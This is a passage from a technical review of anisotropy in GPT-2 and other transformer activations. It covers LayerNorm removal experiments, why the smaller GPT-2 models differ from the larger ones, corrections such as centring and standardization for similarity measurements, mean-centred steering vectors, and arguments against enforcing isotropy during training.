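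Frequent words should show this effect most strongly if they stay closest to their centres. Bernas and colleagues found that the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the centre. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

The main test covered ten models, not including GPT-2. It applied principal component analysis to activations from the first 30 percent of training to find the directions with the most variation, then compared the strength of the gradient in these directions with its strength in an equal number of directions at right angles to them. At the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, the squared size of the gradient per direction was 20.6 times as large in the main directions as in the others early in training, and 1.6 times as large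 late in training. Removing the main directions usually made the gradients more isotropic than removing the others did.

Much of the first result would occur even if the theory were wrong. The gradient of a linear layer's weights is a sum of products, each multiplying an error signal by the layer's input. Even if the error signals were unrelated to the inputs, the gradient would be strongest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, which are the directions principal component analysis selects. The experiment is consistent with a self-reinforcing process but does not isolate one.

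The theory also concerns a different kind of anisotropy. Bernas and colleagues subtract a mean from the activations and use a version of IsoScore, which ignores means. Their mechanism could explain why activations vary along few directions, but not why GPT-2's activations share a long common mean vector.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm's rescaling from all four GPT-2 models. They replaced each token's standard deviation with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On OpenWebText, the loss was only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in models fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm in place.

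Removing LayerNorm changed the first token's activation most. In GPT-2 medium, its length normally grows from about 500 to 3,600, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to an attention head in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. This is partly because training included an extra penalty on differences in scale between tokens, but the researchers saw the same change without the penalty. The share of attention heads with a sink, defined as giving the first token at least 30 percent of their attention, fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent.

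The first token's extreme length is therefore a by-product of training with LayerNorm, and the model does not need it to predict text. The length does little harm while LayerNorm is in place, but the same activation would overwhelm the next layer once the divisor is fixed. Removing LayerNorm should greatly reduce the variance-based anisotropy that first tokens can cause in the middle layers, but it should affect the average cosine much less.

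The experiment also suggests a possible use for a long shared component at the end of the network. The last MLP of GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but raise or lower the scores of all tokens about equally. These neurons add length in directions that barely affect the ranking of tokens, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else and the predictions become less certain. For example, if the useful part of an activation has length 1 and the neurons add a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, the useful part is about a third as large after LayerNorm as it would be without them.

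Baroni and colleagues replaced the inputs of three such neurons with their averages. The loss rose in the original model but not in the one without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. If the last block's mean output in GPT-2 small serves the same purpose, it should change the scores of all tokens by similar amounts. These changes are easy to calculate from the weights.

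Baroni and colleagues do not report average cosines, but they have published the models. Measuring these cosines in the models' last layers would show whether LayerNorm helps maintain the anisotropy. The versions fine-tuned with LayerNorm could show whether further training on English reduces it, as training on other languages does, although 300 steps for GPT-2 small may be too few.

### The break between GPT-2 medium and large

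Attention, the general Transformer design, and the shared input and output embeddings cannot explain the break, because all four GPT-2 models have them. Outlier coordinates do not explain it either. In Kaul and colleagues' retrained models, kurtosis at ordinary tokens rose with size, from 141.5 at 130 million parameters to 351.9 at 1.4 billion, whereas the last-layer anisotropy of OpenAI's models falls as they get larger.

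The combination of rare tokens and Adam fits somewhat better. At each amount of training data, the mean embedding shifts by almost the same amount in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models with 125 and 355 million parameters, and by less in their model with 760 million. But the drop is small. At 20 billion tokens, the estimated average cosine between embeddings falls from 0.67 to 0.53, while the average cosine between last-layer activations in OpenAI's models falls from 0.75 to 0.30. By another of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's measures, the partition score, the largest change is instead between 125 and 355 million parameters.

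Comparing models from several families separates size from the details of training.

| Parameters | Strongly anisotropic at the last layer | Less anisotropic at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 124 to 160 million | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | GPT-Neo-125M, OPT-125M |
| 350 to 410 million | GPT-2 medium | OPT-350M, Pythia-410M |
| Over 750 million | None | GPT-2 large and XL, Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B, larger GPT-Neo and OPT models |

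In this comparison, only smaller models are strongly anisotropic at the last layer, but many small models are not. GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M have the same width and number of blocks, but only one of them is strongly anisotropic. Small size may make a model more susceptible, but something else in its training must determine whether it becomes strongly anisotropic.

The self-reinforcing process that Machina and Mercer describe fits this pattern best, because it can turn a small difference between training runs into a large one. Once the activations have a large enough component in a common direction, training updates strengthen it, and a model that stays below that threshold remains less anisotropic. GPT-2 small and medium may have passed the threshold while large and XL did not. This would also be consistent with Conjecture's finding that the two smaller models have larger weights, since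 the gain and bias of the final LayerNorm in Pythia-70M grew as isotropy declined.

The runs may have differed in learning rate, which Radford and colleagues tuned separately for each GPT-2 model, or in weight decay. In Kar's analysis, weight decay shrinks the mean embedding by a fixed proportion at each step, which works against Adam's shift. OpenAI did not release intermediate checkpoints of GPT-2, so researchers cannot measure how the last layer's average cosine changed during the original runs. They could instead train models of GPT-2 medium's size with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, and measure the cosine throughout training. A sudden rise in some runs but not in others would support this explanation, and a gradual change in all of them would count against it.

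## Correcting similarity measurements for anisotropy

Ethayarajh concluded that GPT-2's last layer is "almost maximally context-specific", meaning that a word's activations in different sentences are barely more similar to each other than random pairs of activations are. To measure this, he averaged the cosine similarity between occurrences of the same word in different sentences, then subtracted the average for random pairs at the same layer. The difference shrank with depth in all three models he tested and was smallest in GPT-2.

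Timkey and van Schijndel reached the opposite conclusion with a different correction. After removing the five coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine, they found that occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random tokens in every layer, so information about a word's identity is still present at the output.

Part of the reversal is a matter of range. Let A be the average cosine between random pairs, and c the cosine between two activations' deviations from the common vector. By the formula used earlier for contrastive search, subtracting the random-pair average leaves

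cos − A = (1 − A) c

Subtracting A from the similarity leaves the factor 1 − A. Suppose c is 0.5 at every layer for two occurrences of "river". With Timkey and van Schijndel's averages for A, the difference is 0.27 at layer 8 and only 0.06 at layer 12. If A is 0.99, close to Ethayarajh's value for the last layer, the difference is 0.005. A smaller difference in later layers is therefore poor evidence that a word's activations have become more context-specific. Dividing the difference by 1 − A would put all layers on the same scale.

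Ethayarajh's estimate of how well one fixed vector could replace a word's activations has a similar limit. For each word, he computed the largest share of the activations' total squared length that lies along a single direction, and subtracted the same share for random words. The result averaged less than 5 percent in every layer. But for activations of similar length, the unadjusted share is at least as large as their average cosine. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, their share is at least 99 percent, so the adjusted figure cannot exceed 1 percent, however similar a word's activations are. Long first-position activations could have the same effect in the middle layers. If they made up a tenth of the random sample, they would account for about 99 percent of its total squared length at layer 8.

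Adler and colleagues' measurements support the reversal, because a token's type still accounts for about a quarter of the variance at layer 11 when all coordinates are weighted equally. For centred activations of similar length, that share is also the expected cosine between two tokens of the same type, so their average cosine should be about 0.25, compared with about zero for random tokens.

### What each correction leaves in place

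After a correction brings the average cosine to zero, one coordinate can still determine which pairs look similar. Suppose four words have activations with four coordinates. The first three coordinates reflect meaning, and are all 1 for "river" and "stream" and all −1 for "cello" and "violin". The fourth is unrelated to meaning, and is 15 for "river" and "cello" but 5 for "stream" and "violin".

| Pair | Original cosine | After centring | After standardization | After removing the top component |
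|---|---|---|---|---|
| river, stream | 0.98 | −0.79 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| river, cello | 0.97 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| river, violin | 0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average over random draws | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The random draws can pick the same word twice.)

Centring subtracts 10 from the fourth coordinate, which leaves +5 or −5. The average cosine drops from 0.94 to zero, but "river" now resembles "cello" and points away from "stream", because the fourth coordinate still contributes 25 of each vector's squared length of 28. Rajaee and Pilehvar plotted a real case of this, in which centred GPT-2 activations form a line.

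Subtracting the average cosine between random pairs lowers every cosine at a layer by the same amount, so the ranking of pairs within that layer stays the same.

Standardization divides the fourth coordinate by its standard deviation of 5, so it counts no more than any other coordinate. "River" is then closer to "stream" than to "cello". Standardization does not remove correlations between coordinates. If 100 of 768 coordinates always rise and fall together, they still act as a single direction with 13 percent of the variance. Standardization also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise.

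In GPT-2, standardization has a further advantage over centring. Coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at position 0, so in 128-token inputs the first token alone adds about 23 to the coordinate's mean and gives it a standard deviation of about 264. Centring therefore leaves every ordinary token with an offset of about −23 in this coordinate. Standardization makes that offset negligible by dividing it by at least 264. But the division also nearly erases the coordinate's information about ordinary tokens, so it is still better to leave out position 0 when computing the means and standard deviations.

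In 2018, Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath proposed a correction called all-but-the-top. It subtracts the mean, finds the principal components, and removes the part of each activation that lies along the first few. They recommended removing one component for every 100 coordinates, or about seven in GPT-2 small. In the example, the top component is the fourth coordinate, and removing it leaves only meaning. But the method selects components by variance, so it can also remove meaningful ones. If the fourth coordinate had varied by 1 around its mean instead of 5, the method would have removed the direction that separates water from music, because that would have been the top component.

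Such a deletion can remove information about tense, as Rajaee and Pilehvar's results on verbs show. They measured distances between occurrences of the same verb in SemCor, a collection of about 37,000 sentences with labelled word senses. In GPT-2, occurrences with the same tense but different meanings were on average 48.2 apart, while those with the same meaning but different tenses were 50.9 apart. Removing the top components within each cluster reduced these distances to 9.53 and 9.49, respectively. This helps in a study of word meaning, where tense is a nuisance, but a study of grammar would lose information it needs.

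Spearman's correlation requires no statistics from other tokens. It replaces each activation's 768 values with their ranks from 1 to 768, then computes the correlation between two sets of ranks. A single coordinate, however large, can contribute only about 3/768, or 0.004, to the result, whereas the constant coordinate of 50 in the earlier example contributed 0.77. But using ranks does not remove a common vector that is spread over many coordinates. When half the coordinates have a mean of +1.8 and half have a mean of −1.8, the rank correlation between unrelated activations is still about 0.73.

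### Agreement with human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines with human judgments to find out which corrections make similarity more meaningful. They used four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related two words are: RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. Excluding words with too few example sentences left 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. Because the raters saw words without context, the researchers averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They measured how well the model's ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

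| Correction | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Standardization | Better in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers |
| Ranks | Better in every layer, but often by less than with standardization |
| Centring | Better in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Centring and removing seven components | Generally better, but still poor in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |

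Without correction, similarities computed from the later layers matched the ratings less well. After standardization, they matched as well as those from the middle layers or better. Earlier researchers had taken the decline as evidence that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token and lose general information about words. At least for word similarity, the last layers kept that information, but a few coordinates masked it in the uncorrected measurements.

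Centring fails in GPT-2's final layer because, as illustrated above, the dominant coordinates have very high variance as well as large means. Removing the top components also fails, which is harder to explain because those components should include the dominant coordinates. In pilot tests, Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing components did not significantly improve GPT-2's final layer, however many they removed. Perhaps many coordinates differ in scale there, not just a few, so that only a method that rescales all 768 is enough.

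Rajaee and Pilehvar obtained much better results by removing components, but they tested whole sentences. They used the STS Benchmark, in which people rated the similarity of sentence pairs, and tuned the number of removed components separately for each model. The scores are rank correlations with the ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Model | No correction | Top components removed | Top components removed within each cluster |
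|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| BERT | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

GPT-2 started with the lowest score and improved the most. Part of the improvement may come from reducing the influence of sentence structure. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that a full stop's nearest neighbours often came from sentences with the same structure but unrelated meanings, and that removing the components made this less common. Removing components can therefore help GPT-2, although it did not help in the word test at the final layer.

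*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (Sajjad, Alam and colleagues, 2021) tested corrections on the same four models, using seven word-similarity datasets and three sets of analogies. Combining standardization with component removal gave the best results, especially in higher layers, probably because the first evens out scales and the second removes correlated directions. Rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 gave worse results than no correction. This is unsurprising, since it makes every value nonnegative and so gives the activations a new common vector.

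Standardization does not always help. It reduced performance when used alone on RoBERTa's last two layers, where variance is very low, and Sajjad and colleagues suspect that it amplified noise. They also warn against it in studies of which coordinates matter to a model, because a coordinate's variance may itself indicate its importance.

Centring is still common in research. Adler and colleagues (2026) centred the activations before computing every geometric measure they reported, for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and cited both anisotropy and the outlier coordinates as reasons. In a separate analysis, they also left out the outlier coordinates, and their method's predictions improved.

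### Mean-centring of steering vectors

The common vector also causes problems for activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its output. One way to make a steering vector is to average the activations from texts that have the desired property. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen and colleagues write this average as

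target mean ≈ αf + b

where f represents the property, α is its average strength, and b is the vector common to all text. Mean-centring subtracts the average activation over a sample of training text, which is approximately b, and leaves αf.

Without the subtraction, steering vectors for different properties are almost the same. If b is ten times as long as αf, and the properties' own directions are at right angles to b and to each other, two uncentred vectors have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. The researchers saw this effect at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, using 200 short stories each for fantasy, science fiction and sports. They listed the tokens whose embeddings had the largest dot product with each vector. Without centring, the top five were identical for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the top five included "enchanted" for fantasy,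 "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

The researchers then tested whether centred vectors change what GPT-2 small writes. They gave the model the first halves of toxic online comments and steered it with a vector made from affectionate texts. Separate classifiers rated the sentiment and toxicity of the continuations. The centred vector produced more positive and less toxic text than the uncentred one, and it also outperformed an earlier method that subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". However, the researchers chose the steering strengths that minimised toxicity, and neither classifier measures whether the text makes sense. Many of the published samples are repetitive or incoherent.

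In another test, they steered GPT-2 small from one story genre to another. The steered model used more words typical of the new genre and fewer typical of the old one. They compared this model with the unsteered one, so the test shows that centred vectors work but not how much the centring contributes.

A test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, isolates the effect better. The researchers extracted vectors for six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, from example prompts. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2 to 45.7 percent, mostly because of large gains on two tasks. Centring did not help at every layer. Differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it would help, perhaps because average cosine similarity depends on how b compares with whole activations, whereas steering depends on how b compares with αf.

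Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, confirmed the benefit on GPT-J but also found a method that works almost as well without the correction. They multiply each activation by a matrix, called a conceptor, instead of adding a vector to it. The conceptor nearly preserves the activation's components in directions where the example activations are large, and shrinks its components in other directions. The table gives accuracy on three of their tasks.

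| Method | Country to capital | Antonyms | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average | 32.0% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| Adding the centred average | 63.9% | 31.2% | 34.3% |
| Conceptor | 81.6% | 52.1% | 59.0% |
| Conceptor with centring | 85.3% | 52.8% | 61.3% |

Centring doubles the simple method's accuracy on capitals but adds less than four percentage points to the conceptor's. This is probably because an uncentred average adds another copy of b to the activation, while a conceptor only preserves the b already there.

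Many newer steering vectors don't need separate centring. A widely used method, described in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), subtracts the mean activation of texts without a property from that of texts with it. Both means contain b, so it cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out. Jorgensen and colleagues had already suggested that earlier methods based on subtraction might be centring implicitly. Mean-centring is still useful for a property with no obvious opposite, such as a story's genre. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses vectors of the same form, subtracting the mean over all examples from the mean for one condition.

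### Arguments against enforcing isotropy

One could train a model to produce more isotropic activations instead of correcting them afterwards. Timkey and van Schijndel suggested penalizing average cosine similarity when training models like GPT-2, as Gao and colleagues had done for machine translation.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, applied this penalty while fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, and found that it changes the mean activation but not the spread. The mean moved towards zero, mainly in one coordinate, but on one task the models' isotropy scores were still between 0.004 and 0.007 out of 1. This is unsurprising, because a model can satisfy the penalty just by removing the common vector.

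They therefore developed a penalty based on IsoScore, which ignores the mean. The training loss becomes

task loss + λ (1 − IsoScore*)

where IsoScore* is a version of the score that remains stable on small batches. A positive λ pushes the model towards isotropy and a negative λ away from it. Across nine language tasks, performance tended to fall as isotropy rose. With a negative λ, the average score over five runs was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, equal in one and lower in five.

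The gains are small, with a median of about 0.3 points, and many are within the variation between runs. Rudman and Eickhoff also tuned λ and another setting that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, which may account for part of the gains. The results are better evidence that forcing isotropy during fine-tuning can hurt performance than that anisotropy is essential. They may not apply to GPT-2, which was not tested, or to training from scratch, where penalties have much longer to take effect.

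Mickus and colleagues' argument that isotropy is incompatible with clusters offers a theoretical reason for such results. A linear classifier works best when activations with the same label are close together and those with different labels are far apart. They argue that isotropy requires large distances between all activations, including those with the same label. The two aims would then be compatible only if no two activations had the same label.

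This argument is too strong, because the derivation ignores the length of the vector of variances, and IsoScore depends only on the variances' relative sizes. Four clusters at the corners of a square have equal variance in every direction of the plane, so they are perfectly isotropic even though they are tightly clustered. Isotropy and clustering do conflict when there are few clusters. If each cluster shrinks to a point, k clusters can spread over at most k − 1 directions, so two or three clusters in 768 dimensions must be highly anisotropic. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 possible next tokens, and one cluster per token would be more than enough to fill all 768 directions.

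Mickus and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this narrower conclusion. They adjusted sentence and word embeddings over 1,000 training steps to improve a linear classifier on four tasks, one with only two labels and another with only three. Clusters became more distinct as isotropy fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. They measured this on the training data, so the results do not show whether isotropy would hurt performance on new examples.

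They also note that isotropy tends to help with tasks that require graded comparisons, such as judging word similarity, searching for relevant documents or matching sentences across languages. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise concludes that the best degree of isotropy may depend on the task.

These objections apply mainly to changing the model and much less to correcting a copy of its activations. Standardization is reversible as long as every coordinate varies, and groups that a linear classifier could separate beforehand always remain linearly separable. In Sajjad and colleagues' experiments, standardization improved both sentence classification and word similarity, especially with activations from the middle and higher layers. Removing principal components is riskier because it discards whatever information they contain.
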